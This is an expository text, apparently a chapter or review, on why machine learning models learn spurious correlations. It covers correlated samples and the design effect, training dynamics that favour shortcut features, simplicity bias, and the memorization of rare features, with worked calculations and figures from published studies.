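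Schwartz and Stanovsky also think that complete balancing would be undesirable even if it were possible. Texts leave much unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with defaults, such as the assumption that people are happy to receive a gift. These defaults are sometimes wrong, but a model without any would be worse at understanding language. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, and they accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalization. As one alternative, they propose adapting large language models with only a few examples, so that the models encounter fewer of the artefacts in big annotated datasets. They concede that a few examples can introduce spurious correlations too, and the smaller the set, the more of these will be coincidences.

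Much of this dispute is about what a model is for. If a correlation is spurious only when it fails in data from elsewhere, the word "amazing" is a genuine signal for someone sorting film reviews. The test can't distinguish genuine signals from spurious ones. In a second dataset, on sentence structure, Gardner and colleagues themselves set aside some highly significant word combinations because the rules of English almost completely determine the answer.

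### Repeated observations from one source

The formulas above assume that the n observations are independent. A thousand medical images from five patients are not, because images of the same patient resemble one another. The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, measures this resemblance. It is 0 when observations from one source are no more alike than observations from different sources, and 1 when they are identical. If each source contributes m observations, the variance of an average is larger than it would be for independent observations by a factor called the *design effect*:

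design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

The *effective sample size* is the number of observations divided by the design effect. With 200 images from each of five patients and an ICC of 0.9, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.9, or about 180, so the 1,000 images carry as much information as about 5.6 independent ones. Taking more images of the same patients hardly helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 5/0.9, which is also about 5.6. Taking 20 images from each of 50 patients would also give 1,000 images, but the effective sample size would be about 55.

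The formula is standard in planning medical studies. *Sample size calculations based on a difference in medians* applies it to a trial with about ten electrodes in each patient. An ICC of 0.2 gives a design effect of 2.8, which raises the required sample from 32 to 90 electrodes per group. Even a small ICC matters when each source has many observations, as *Intracluster correlation coefficients for neonatal trials* points out. With 1,000 observations per source, an ICC of 0.01 gives a design effect of 11.

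The design effect describes the precision of an average, but it also applies approximately to the match between a feature and a label when all of a patient's images have the same label. In the extreme case, the feature is also the same in all of a patient's images, like a visible pacemaker. If half of all patients have such a feature, regardless of disease, it has a 1 in 32 chance of agreeing with the labels of all 1,000 images from five patients. It has the same chance of disagreeing with all of them, which is just as useful to a model. The chance of a perfect match in either direction is therefore 1 in 16, the same as for five independent examples. A developer who treated the images as independent would calculate a chance close to zero.

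Biologists call this mistake *pseudoreplication*. In *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018) examined a random sample of published experiments in which researchers treated parent animals and measured the effects in their offspring. They found pseudoreplication in 46% of the studies and correct replication in 22%. The other 32% gave too little information to judge.

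The same problem affects tests of language models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examines DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several questions about it wrong. Accounting for this made the standard error of the score 3.05 times as large, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

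### Independent sources and interventions

New examples are most informative when they come from different people, places and equipment. A coincidence is unlikely to recur in several independent samples, and an artefact will recur only if the sources share its cause, as they sometimes do. Gardner and colleagues note that hiring more annotators cancels out personal habits but not biases the annotators share, such as those that come from the same written instructions.

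The number of sources can also matter less than the variety within each one. Open X-Embodiment is a collection of over a million recorded robot episodes, assembled from many smaller datasets. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three robot-control models trained on it. When asked to put a spoon on a towel, all three tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the collection. Xing and colleagues trace such errors to narrow datasets that barely overlap. For two datasets with no tasks or camera viewpoints in common, they measure the correlation between task and viewpoint on a scale from 0 to 1 and show that it equals

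4 / (C + 4),

where C is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two datasets, in bits. If each dataset has one task filmed from one viewpoint, C is 0 and the correlation is perfect. With eight equally common tasks and eight equally common viewpoints in each, C is 12 and the correlation falls to 0.25. The number of episodes doesn't appear in the formula. Overlap between the datasets weakens the correlation further, for example when both include the same viewpoints.

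Pooling sources can even create a new spurious correlation. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models to detect diseases in chest X-rays, using data from one hospital or two. They measured accuracy separately for patients with and without the disease at each of the two hospitals. In 43% of comparisons, adding the second hospital's data reduced the lowest of these four accuracies. Diseases were more common at some hospitals than at others, so a model trained on pooled data could predict disease from signs of which hospital an X-ray came from, even though those signs predict nothing within a single hospital. Developers should therefore check that a pattern holds in each source separately.

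Splitting a single dataset is a weaker check. *UNMASK* describes an automated search for spurious correlations in text. The search finds features that correlate with a label in one part of a dataset and keeps those that also correlate with it in another. This removes most coincidences, but an artefact of how the data was collected will be present in both parts.

The other way to check a pattern is an *intervention*, changing the feature while leaving everything else as it was. If the correct label stays the same, the feature doesn't determine it, however strong the correlation. For example, a husky photographed on snow is still a husky when photographed on grass. An intervention tests whether the feature has an effect on the label, so it doesn't show whether the correlation is stable. A husky is still a husky without its collar, but only data from other sources can show whether a collar is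 reliable evidence that an animal is a husky rather than a wolf.

A correlation in the training data doesn't prove that a model uses it, so developers can also change an input to test whether a trained model uses a feature. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, did this with film reviews that contained a numerical score such as "8/10". Deleting the score changed the model's prediction for 9% of the reviews, and replacing it with the opposite extreme changed it for 38%. In *UNMASK*, one language model rewrote sentences to remove a feature and another checked that the meaning stayed the same. Of ten features that correlated with the labels in MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI, the model BERT relied on nine and the newer RoBERTa on six. In a test on sentiment, the method found no feature that the model relied on.

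Whether changing a feature should change a model's prediction depends on the feature. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) contrasts a director's name in a film review with the word "not". Changing the name shouldn't affect the prediction, but removing "not" often should, because the label depends on that word in combination with the rest of the sentence. To test whether a model relies too heavily on "not", a researcher has to keep the word and change the rest of the sentence, which introduces new features. These new features can affect the results, as Joshi and colleagues show with word overlap between premise and hypothesis, another feature of the same kind as "not". They tested a larger version of RoBERTa on pairs with high overlap but no entailment. It got 94% right on pairs from MNLI but only 56% on HANS, a specially written set. The HANS sentences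 use constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice, so some of the errors may be due to unfamiliar grammar instead of reliance on overlap.

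## Why training settles on a spurious feature when a better one is available

Using a spurious feature sometimes makes a model more accurate on data like its training set. If bushes partly hide the animal in many photographs, shape gives the right label only most of the time, and the background adds information. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, point out that even the most accurate possible classifier for such data would use both. It is harder to explain why a model uses the background when shape predicts every label and is just as easy to extract, while the background is sometimes wrong. Nagarajan and colleagues studied tasks of this kind and found two separate reasons why this happens. Further reasons apply when the core feature is noisy or complicated.

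### The first steps of training

The standard training method, *gradient descent*, starts with all weights at or near zero and changes them in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the *loss* fastest. The loss is a smooth substitute for the number of errors. It is high for a confident wrong answer and close to zero for a confident right one.

The simplest case is a *linear classifier*, which adds up the features, each multiplied by a weight, and predicts the label from the sign of the total. Suppose the labels and features are all +1 or −1. At the start every total is zero, so every example has the same influence on the first step. That step changes each weight in proportion to the average of feature × label over the training set. The product is 1 when the two agree and −1 when they disagree. If they agree in a share p of the examples, the average is

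p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

A core feature that always agrees with the label gets a step of 1, a background feature that agrees 90% of the time gets a step of 0.8, and a feature that agrees exactly half the time gets a step of 0.

Later steps are smaller, because examples that the model already classifies correctly contribute less and less to the loss. With one core feature that is always right, one spurious feature and a loss that shrinks exponentially, Nagarajan and colleagues solve the equations exactly. After training time t, which is the number of steps multiplied by their size, the weights are

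core weight = ½ [ln(1 + 2pt) + ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

spurious weight = ½ [ln(1 + 2pt) − ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)].

The spurious weight rises throughout training towards a limit of ½ ln(p / (1 − p)), while the core weight keeps growing, but only as fast as ln t. The ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight therefore declines as 1/ln t, but training never removes the spurious weight. The table shows this ratio for a training set of 20 examples.

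| Training time t | Spurious feature agrees with 18 of 20 labels | Spurious feature agrees with 12 of 20 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

With a step size of 0.01, a training time of 10,000 is a million steps. The ratio at that point is 0.13, and halving it would take about 6,000 times as long.

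Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect a *statistical skew*, because it comes from how many examples fit the spurious correlation and how many don't. They prove the 1/ln t rate for a wider class of tasks with many core features, as long as the core features vary in the same way in both groups.

To isolate the effect in neural networks, researchers made two copies of each image, one with an added feature that agreed with the label and one with a feature that disagreed. The added feature was useless in this control set. They then made a lopsided set by repeating the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others 10 to 1. Repeating images adds no new ones, so any rule that fits the control set also fits the lopsided set. They trained networks to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 and to sort small photographs into ten categories. On both tasks, networks trained on the lopsided set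 were less accurate than those trained on the control set when the added feature changed at test time.

### How the first step absorbs coincidences

In these formulas, p is the share of training examples in which the feature agrees with the label, whether that agreement comes from biased collection or from chance. For a feature set by coin toss, 2p − 1 has a standard deviation of 1/√n, or about 0.22 with 20 examples, so the first step typically gives it about a fifth of the weight of a perfect core feature.

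A weight on one spurious feature does little damage. In the two-feature case, the core feature's weight is always larger, so the classifier is right even when the spurious feature disagrees. But a model usually has many irrelevant features, and their weights add up.

Suppose a classifier is trained on 20 examples with one core feature and 1,000 irrelevant ones. After the first step, the core feature contributes 1 to the total for the correct label, in units of the step size. Each training example also shifts the weight on every irrelevant feature by 1/20 in the direction that favors its own label. When the classifier sees that example again, these shifts add up to 50, with a random variation of about 7, so it gets all 20 training examples right. On a new example, the irrelevant features contribute zero on average, with the same variation of about 7. Because this variation is much larger than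 the core feature's contribution of 1, the classifier is right only about 56% of the time.

The training set contained enough information to identify the core feature. As calculated earlier, the expected number of irrelevant features that match all 20 labels is only 0.002, so the core feature is almost certainly the only perfect match, and a search for the single best feature would find it. Gradient descent instead adjusts every weight at once, and after it has fitted all 20 examples, little loss remains to correct the result. The classifier produced by the first step reaches about 84% accuracy on new data with 1,000 training examples and 98% with 4,000. The number of examples it needs is proportional to the number of features, as in the one-in-ten rule, rather than to the logarithm of that number.

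Nagarajan and colleagues showed a similar build-up with a planted correlation. They added a second layer of pixels to images of digits. Each added pixel agreed with the label only 55% or 60% of the time, but together they predicted it almost perfectly. When the researchers reversed all the added pixels at test time, the network's accuracy fell to zero.

### The preference for small weights

With unlimited training time, gradient descent would make the spurious weight negligible in the two-feature case. In other datasets, the classifier it approaches in the long run still gives the spurious feature more than negligible weight.

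The *margin* of an example is the classifier's total multiplied by the correct label, so it is positive when the answer is right. Doubling all the weights doubles every margin without changing any answer, so to compare classifiers fairly, one can require a margin of at least 1 on every training example and ask how large the weights must be. The usual measure of the weights' size is the *norm*, the square root of the sum of their squares. The *maximum-margin* classifier is the one that meets this requirement with the smallest norm. Under common losses, gradient descent on a linear classifier approaches the maximum-margin classifier if a linear classifier can fit the training set perfectly.

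Favouring weights with a small norm spreads weight across features. In the ten photographs of wolves and huskies, snow, watermark and build all matched the label. Using build alone requires a weight of 1, which gives a norm of 1. Giving each of the three features a weight of 1/3 produces the same margins with a norm of 0.58. A wolf photographed in a wildlife park, with neither snow nor watermark, then scores 1/3 − 1/3 − 1/3 = −1/3, so the classifier labels it a husky.

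If every animal had an equally distinct build, a single training photograph of a wolf without snow or watermark would be enough to prevent this. It would force the weight on build up to 1, and the smallest-norm solution would then give the other two features no weight. For the same reason, the maximum-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature in the two-feature case, however strong the correlation.

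Real examples vary in difficulty. Suppose build runs from 5 for an unmistakable wolf to −5 for an unmistakable husky, and the hardest animals score 1 or −1. Snow matches the label in 100 photographs, including some of hard animals, and is misleading in two more, both of unmistakable animals. Weights of 0.5 on build and 0.5 on snow give the hard animals a margin of 1 and the two exceptions a margin of 2. These weights have a norm of 0.71, whereas reaching a margin of 1 with build alone takes a norm of 1. A classifier trained to reach that margin with the smallest norm therefore relies on snow, and will label a wolf on grass a husky if its build scores 0.8. Adding one hard exception to the training set, such as a wolf on grass with a build of 1, would reduce the weight on snow to zero.

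The few exceptions to a spurious correlation are unlikely to include a hard example. Nagarajan and colleagues measured the smallest norm a classifier needs to fit training sets of different sizes, using images of digits and photographs, and found that it grew with the number of examples. The norm can't shrink as examples are added, because the classifier must still fit the earlier ones. They haven't proved why it grows so much, but they suspect that larger sets contain rarer and harder examples. They call the gap between the norms needed to fit the exceptions and the whole set a *geometric skew*.

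Let r be the norm needed to fit the exceptions using core features alone, divided by the norm needed to fit the whole training set in that way. For a spurious feature that takes the values +1 and −1, their simplified result is

1 − 2√r ≤ spurious weight ≤ 1/r − 1.

If r is 0.01, the spurious weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the spurious feature lowers the total by twice its weight, so an example with a margin of 1 drops to −0.6 or lower, and the classifier gets it wrong. If r is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11 and the same example keeps a margin of at least 0.78. The lower bound of 0.8 leaves out correction terms, which are small only when fitting the whole set through core features requires large weights. When these terms are negligible, the full proof gives a stronger bound of 1 − 2r, or 0.98 in the first case.

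The bounds apply to linear classifiers, but Nagarajan and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain a failure in a neural network that distinguished cats from dogs. They tinted almost all of the 18,000 training pictures blue and about 20 green, regardless of the animal. When every test picture was green, accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points. Each picture appeared in both the blue and green colour channels at different strengths, so subtracting green from blue gives a copy of a blue-tinted picture and a negative of a green-tinted one. A rule that uses this difference therefore works on all but about 20 training pictures. Counting how often each colour occurs with each label would not have revealed the problem.

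### Memorizing the exceptions

When the core feature is noisy, a model that relies on it must memorize the examples that the feature doesn't predict. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues argue in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020) that large models tend to favour whichever feature leaves fewer examples to memorize.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs of birds, and the background is misleading in 50. Shape is the core feature, but blur and odd poses make the model misjudge it in 200. An overparameterized model can reach zero training error using either feature, but it has to memorize 50 photographs if it uses the background and 200 if it uses shape.

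Sagawa and colleagues make this precise with a linear classifier that has one core feature, one spurious feature and a large number of *noise features*, which are random numbers unrelated to the label. With far more noise features than examples, each example has a nearly unique pattern of noise. The classifier can memorize an example by putting weight on its pattern, which hardly affects any other example. Each memorized example adds a similar amount to the square of the norm. For constants a, b and c that don't depend on the number of examples, they show that

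- some classifier that uses the spurious feature and not the core feature fits the training set with a squared norm of at most a + b × (number of exceptions);
- every classifier that uses the core feature and not the spurious feature needs a squared norm of at least c × (number of all examples).

If exceptions are rare enough, the spurious feature allows a smaller norm than the core feature does, so the maximum-margin classifier favours it. Sagawa and colleagues prove that the classifier can then perform very poorly on the *minority groups*, the examples in which the spurious correlation does not hold. When at most one example in 2,001 is an exception and the spurious feature is much less noisy than the core feature, a sufficiently overparameterized classifier has a *worst-group error*, the highest error rate on any group, of at least two-thirds. The worst-group error can be below a quarter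 if there are no noise features and the minority groups are given extra weight in training.

The theorem requires at least 100 exceptions, so it doesn't cover very small samples, but the same comparison applies to them. If 1,000 features are set by coin toss across 20 examples, about two or three of them will match the label, or its opposite, in at least 17 examples. A model that relies on one of these features has to memorize at most three examples. If it can read the core feature correctly in only 15 examples, relying on that feature leaves five to memorize.

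### Does a larger model make the problem worse?

Sagawa and colleagues tested the effect of model size on two image datasets. In CelebA, which contains celebrity portraits, the task was to recognise blond hair, and the smallest group was blond men. In Waterbirds, the smallest group was waterbirds on land. The researchers gave small groups extra weight in training so that all four combinations of label and spurious feature counted equally. They also created a simulated dataset of 3,000 examples, 10% of which were exceptions to the spurious correlation.

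| Dataset | Worst-group error of the best small model | Worst-group error of models with zero training error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Simulated data | 28.5% | About 55% |

Average error fell as models got larger in all three cases, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen a large model. In CelebA, the best small model was the narrowest network tested, and it still misclassified 12.4% of its worst group during training.

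A small model cannot memorize the exceptions to a spurious pattern, so giving them extra weight pushes it toward a pattern that works for every group. The extra weight has little effect on a large model, which can fit the exceptions individually. If the large model is linear, the effect disappears in the long run, because training converges to the maximum-margin classifier, which has to fit every example regardless of its weight.

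Without the extra weight on small groups, worst-group error was high at every model size. The experiments therefore show that increasing model size can undo one remedy for spurious correlations, but not that small models are generally safe. In the simulated data, larger models did better on the worst group when the groups were equal in size or when the researchers removed the spurious signal. Balancing the groups in CelebA and Waterbirds by discarding examples had a similar effect, though it has a drawback that a later section discusses.

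*Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022), which planted patterns in a few training images, found that larger networks do not always learn such patterns more easily. Sagawa and colleagues themselves cite research in which larger models performed better under some other kinds of distribution shift. The effect of size depends on the training method, the number of examples that break the spurious pattern, and the noise in the core feature.

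### Simple features and available features

The animal's shape is usually a more complicated feature than the colour of the ground. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules first. This *simplicity bias* often helps them generalize, but it can also lead them to ignore a better feature.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the labels. One piece is enough if all positive examples have a value above zero and all negative examples have a value below it. The boundary needs four pieces if the labels alternate in five bands along the feature's range.

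Researchers trained networks on data with one simple feature and many banded ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which broke its link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the banded features at once made no difference, even when there were 249 of them. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the networks learned the banded ones with perfect accuracy.

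Shah and colleagues found the same with images when they placed a handwritten 0 above each photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 above each photograph of a truck. Four well-known types of image network learned to classify the images using only the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Simplicity can even outweigh accuracy. In another experiment, the simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each banded feature could predict all of them. Networks still relied on the simple feature alone and misclassified about 5% of new examples drawn from the same source as the training set. Shah and colleagues tried many training settings, and none helped, but they caution that others might.

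These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the same happens more widely. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say that this research uses partly artificial data because there is no general, rigorous definition of a "feature". They supply one for networks with a single hidden layer and establish that those networks have a simplicity bias.

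Examining a network before training is another way to predict which feature it will prefer. An untrained network has random weights, but its internal values already carry information about the input. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested how accurately a simple linear classifier could recover colour, shape and texture from those values. Colour was the easiest to recover, then shape, then texture. When they trained networks on images in which two of these features predicted the label equally well, the networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. Training sometimes made the neglected feature harder to recover.

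Hermann and Lampinen also compared an easy feature with a difficult one, using only 256 training examples. The difficult feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy feature than on the difficult one once the easy feature agreed with the label 80% of the time.

Both correlations were planted, and chance would almost never produce 80% agreement in 256 examples. In 20 examples, though, about 12 of 1,000 coin-toss features would match the labels at least that well. A small sample may also contain too few examples for a network to learn a complicated core feature.

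*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, how well it predicts the label, from its *availability*, roughly how easily a model can extract it. In experiments that varied the two independently, deep networks relied on available features more than the statistically best classifier would. In practice the two can be hard to separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), which estimates availability from a mathematical approximation of network training, found that a shortcut's measured availability rose as its correlation with the label increased.

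### A shortcut that blocks a better rule

Simplicity bias does more harm when a network learns the simple feature first and does not then move on to the better one. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that this happens in one setting.

In their task, the correct label depends on two features that are each +1 or −1. The label is positive if the two differ and negative if they are the same, a rule known as *exclusive or*, or XOR. Neither feature predicts the label by itself. A third, spurious feature matches the label in all but a small share λ of cases. The remaining features are noise. The network has two layers and is trained with *stochastic gradient descent*, which bases each step on a random batch of examples.

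At first, the weights for the spurious feature and for the XOR rule both grow by a similar percentage at each step. The spurious feature also receives a direct push from its correlation with the label. The corresponding push towards XOR is smaller by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of features, or about 100 when there are 10,000 features. The spurious feature therefore dominates early on.

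The spurious feature then slows the learning of XOR. Once the network confidently classifies most examples by the spurious feature, those examples have little loss left and barely affect the weights. The exceptions, which the spurious feature misclassifies, still push the weights towards XOR, but there are too few of them to have much effect. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, after the number of steps that would be enough to learn XOR if the spurious feature were absent, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and zero on the exceptions.

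The proof requires exceptions to become ever rarer as the number of features grows. If their share is fixed and large enough, simulations suggest that the network can eventually learn XOR. Some of its units then specialise in XOR while others keep the shortcut, which never disappears completely. In a simplified version with a single unit, the XOR weight starts to grow at a rate of

2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ)

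once the shortcut has levelled off. This is 0.40 when one example in ten is an exception, 0.09 for one in 100 and 0.014 for one in 1,000. Rare exceptions therefore delay the better rule for a long time even when they don't prevent it.

### From planted correlations to coincidences

Most of this research concerns correlations in the source of the data. Sagawa and colleagues, Shah and colleagues, and LaBonte and Muthukumar specify a population in which the unwanted feature predicts the label, and Hermann and Lampinen built the correlations into their data. The two main results of Nagarajan and colleagues depend instead on quantities measured in the training set, so they apply directly to a chance pattern if their other conditions hold.

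The other mechanisms should operate on coincidences too, because training cannot distinguish a coincidence from a lasting correlation using the examples alone. Going through a fixed training set repeatedly amounts to sampling from a small population that consists only of those examples. In the population formed by the ten wolf and husky photographs, every animal photographed in snow is a wolf.

The mathematical guarantees do not carry over so easily to small samples, because most of them require large ones. For a network with 100 input features, Shah and colleagues' theorem requires on the order of 10,000 examples or more. In a sample of 10,000, an irrelevant feature's value of 2p − 1 is typically about 0.01. In a sample of 20, it can easily be 0.6 for the strongest of many features, but then the noise features also match the labels by accident, which the theorem effectively rules out. LaBonte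 and Muthukumar assume new examples at every step, so a coincidence in one batch would average out over later ones. For small samples, their results support the general mechanism but not the exact rates or error figures.

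## How a handful of examples can teach a false rule inside a large dataset

For a rare feature, the relevant sample size is the number of examples that contain it, not the size of the dataset. If only three of 60,000 training images have a pink background, those three are the only evidence about which label goes with pink backgrounds, and the other 59,997 contain no counterexamples.

Suppose the images fall into ten equally common classes and a feature is unrelated to the class. If the feature occurs in k images, the chance that all k belong to the same class is 10^(1−k), which is 1 in 10 for two images, 1 in 100 for three and 1 in 10,000 for five. A feature that occurs in only one image is certain to occur in only one class. Among 10,000 such features that each occur in three images, about 100 will occur in only one class. If the dataset doubled in size, most of these features would also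 turn up in other classes, but the new images would have rare features of their own.

### Patterns added to a few images

In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri tested whether networks learn such matches by planting some in three public image collections. MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) have 60,000 training images each, and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) has 50,000. In each experiment, the researchers added a pattern to between 0 and 5,000 images of one class, or at most 1,000 for CIFAR-10. They used three small shapes, three patterns of random noise across the whole image, and one pattern that resembled the digit 1, which they added to images of the digit 0.

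The *spurious score* is the share of test images for which adding the pattern raises the predicted probability of the chosen class by more than 1 divided by the number of classes. With ten classes, the threshold is ten percentage points. The reported scores are averages over five networks with different random starting weights.

For the brightest noise pattern, the score rose significantly between zero and three patterned training images in all six cases (two classes in each collection), and in some cases one image was enough. The small shapes generally had lower scores, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that spread-out patterns are easier to learn. But bright noise across a whole image is also a stronger signal than a small shape, which may explain part of the difference. The networks also learned the pattern that resembled a 1, even though it overlapped with the core feature of another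 class.

A rise of ten percentage points in probability often leaves the network's answer unchanged, so accuracy is a stricter test. On ordinary test images, accuracy hardly varied with the number of patterned training images, staying between 97.6% and 98.3% on MNIST, 85.9% and 90.3% on Fashion-MNIST, and 87.6% and 89.3% on CIFAR-10. The researchers also added the pattern to test images from the other classes. Strong patterns reduced accuracy on these images even for networks trained without them, and accuracy fell further once about 10 to 100 training images had the pattern. One to three examples can therefore shift a network's probabilities, but changing many of its answers takes more examples.

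In *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks*, Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022) studied the extreme case of a single image. They put a tiny letter A in the corner of one training image and later compared the network's response to the letter with its response to a random patch in the same place. They repeated this with 100 randomly chosen images. In the five strongest cases on MNIST and the five strongest on CIFAR-10, the letter raised the average probability of the marked image's label by four to six percentage points. For some images, it lowered the probability.

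The outcome also depends on the randomness of training. In *Neural networks memorise personal information from one sample* (Hartley, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023), researchers trained 100 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same letter in one image. The letter significantly raised the probability of that image's label in 46 networks, with an average rise of three percentage points. They also put the fictitious patient name "JOHN" on one chest X-ray. Six of ten networks responded to it, with an average rise of only 0.7 points. This second test used unmarked images for comparison instead of random patches, so some of the networks might have reacted to the name even if it had not been in their training data.

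Hartley and colleagues found that a unique feature is easier to learn when nothing else in the data resembles it. In a toy dataset, one example had a value of 1 in a dimension where all the others had 0, and 83% of 500 networks learned to associate that value with the example's label. When the other examples varied randomly in the same dimension, only 41% did. By this reasoning, a name on an X-ray should be easier to learn if no other X-ray has writing on it.

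### Why a few examples can have a large effect

Yang and colleagues solved a simplified version of the problem exactly. A linear regression has to separate two classes using a noisy core feature and a pattern that occurs in a few examples of one class. Let q be the share of all training examples that have the pattern, and let R be the pattern's squared strength divided by the variance of the noise in the same part of the input. When the pattern is rare and the regression has no penalty on large weights, their result simplifies to

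effect of the pattern on the prediction ≈ M × qR / (1 + qR).

The version here corrects the paper's printed formula, which has the pattern's strength in some places where the core feature's should be. M is the largest effect the pattern can have. It equals v / (v + s²), where v is the variance of the noise in the core feature and s is the core feature's strength. If the core feature has no noise, M is zero, because the pattern has nothing left to explain.

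The table shows how much of the maximum effect the pattern reaches in a dataset of 60,000 images. R is 100 when the pattern is ten times as strong as the typical noise, and 10,000 when it is a hundred times as strong.

| Images with the pattern | R = 100 | R = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 33% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 63% |
| 100 | 14% | 94% |

Yang and colleagues describe the sudden rise as a phase transition at zero. For any finite R, though, the effect at first grows steeply and in proportion to the number of patterned images. It becomes a true jump if there is no noise, as when a corner of the image is black in all the other examples. They don't claim that the formula applies to neural networks.

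### Rare features in natural photographs

Planted patterns are sharper and more uniform than most natural features. Yang and colleagues therefore also used NICO++, a collection of about 56,000 photographs labelled with both an object and a setting, such as autumn or grass. They removed one setting from the training images, then put back a few photographs that showed it with a single object, such as airplanes in autumn. If the network learned to link autumn with airplanes, it would mistake other objects in autumn scenes for airplanes. Ten photographs were enough to increase such mistakes significantly in five of nine trials. Although the features were natural, the researchers had created the link artificially by removing every photograph that would have contradicted it.

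*Stolen Memories* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2019) describes an unplanned match between a person and a background colour. The researchers trained a network to recognise well-known people, and one training picture of the former British prime minister Tony Blair had a distinctive pink background. They used a method that highlights the parts of an image that most influence a prediction. In three test pictures of Blair, the network relied mainly on his face, but in the training picture it relied on the pink background.

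Yang and colleagues retell this finding as the classifier giving "Tony Blair" a higher probability for every image with a pink background. But the original evidence comes from only one training picture, and Leino and Fredrikson do not report testing pictures of other people with a pink background.

Suppose every celebrity wears sunglasses in 10% of their photographs, but one happens to wear them in 30% of their training pictures. A network may then treat sunglasses as evidence for that person. With ten training pictures per person, about seven in 100 celebrities would have sunglasses in at least three by chance. With 100 pictures per person, the chance of reaching 30% is less than one in a million. Adding more celebrities doesn't lower these chances, because they depend on the number of pictures of each person.

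Such quirks can also help a *membership inference attack*, which tries to determine whether a model trained on a particular example. Leino and Fredrikson built one that looks for a model's use of coincidental features, which can reveal that an example was in the training data even when the model's answer is correct. Yang and colleagues used a simpler attack that looks only at the model's output. When few training images had the pattern, this attack was generally more accurate on images with the pattern than on those without it.

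*How Spurious Features Are Memorized* (2023) presents a theory of how models memorize features unrelated to the label. It removes the core feature from a training example and measures how closely the model's output still follows that example's label. This depends partly on how similar the model's internal representation of the remaining spurious part is to that of the full example.

### The value of learning from single examples

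A model that ignored anything it had seen only once or twice would avoid many of these errors, but *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that it would also be less accurate. Most classes contain many kinds of example, such as different species of bird in different poses. A few kinds are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a *long tail*, so a training set will contain many kinds only once.

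Suppose a dataset of 50,000 images has a single picture of an unusual bird. If about one in 50,000 future images will show the same kind of bird, the model should learn from that picture. If the picture is a freak that will hardly ever recur, learning from it brings almost no benefit. A single picture gives the model no way to tell which case it is in, so to get the useful examples right it must fit the useless ones too. Feldman puts a number on the cost:

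expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of once-only examples that the model gets wrong).

Here τ is the average frequency, in the population, of the kinds of example that occur exactly once in the training set. Feldman calculates it for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. Then τ is about 0.47/50,000, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. If there were ten classes, a model that guessed the labels of those examples would have an error about seven percentage points above the best achievable error of about 15%.

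Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory by training thousands of networks on random subsets of standard image collections. They measured how strongly an image was memorized by how much more likely networks were to classify it correctly when it was in their training data. In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the increase was at least 30 percentage points for about 32% of the training images. Removing those images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing an equally large random set lowered it by about 2.6. They also found 1,462 test images, 2.9% of the total, whose correct classification depended noticeably on particular memorized images. For 1,298 of them, it depended on just one, which usually looked like the test image.

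This evidence concerns whole examples, not individual features. A network can learn from its only picture of a rare bird by using the plumage or an odd branch in the background, and only the plumage is likely to help with the next picture. The long-tail theory therefore doesn't justify learning coincidental features. But a method that limits the influence of every single example weakens the learning of both useful and coincidental features. Feldman cites networks trained with *differential privacy*, a guarantee that no one example changes the result by much. Their accuracy on photographs of house numbers was 82.7%, compared with 92.8% for the same networks without the guarantee.

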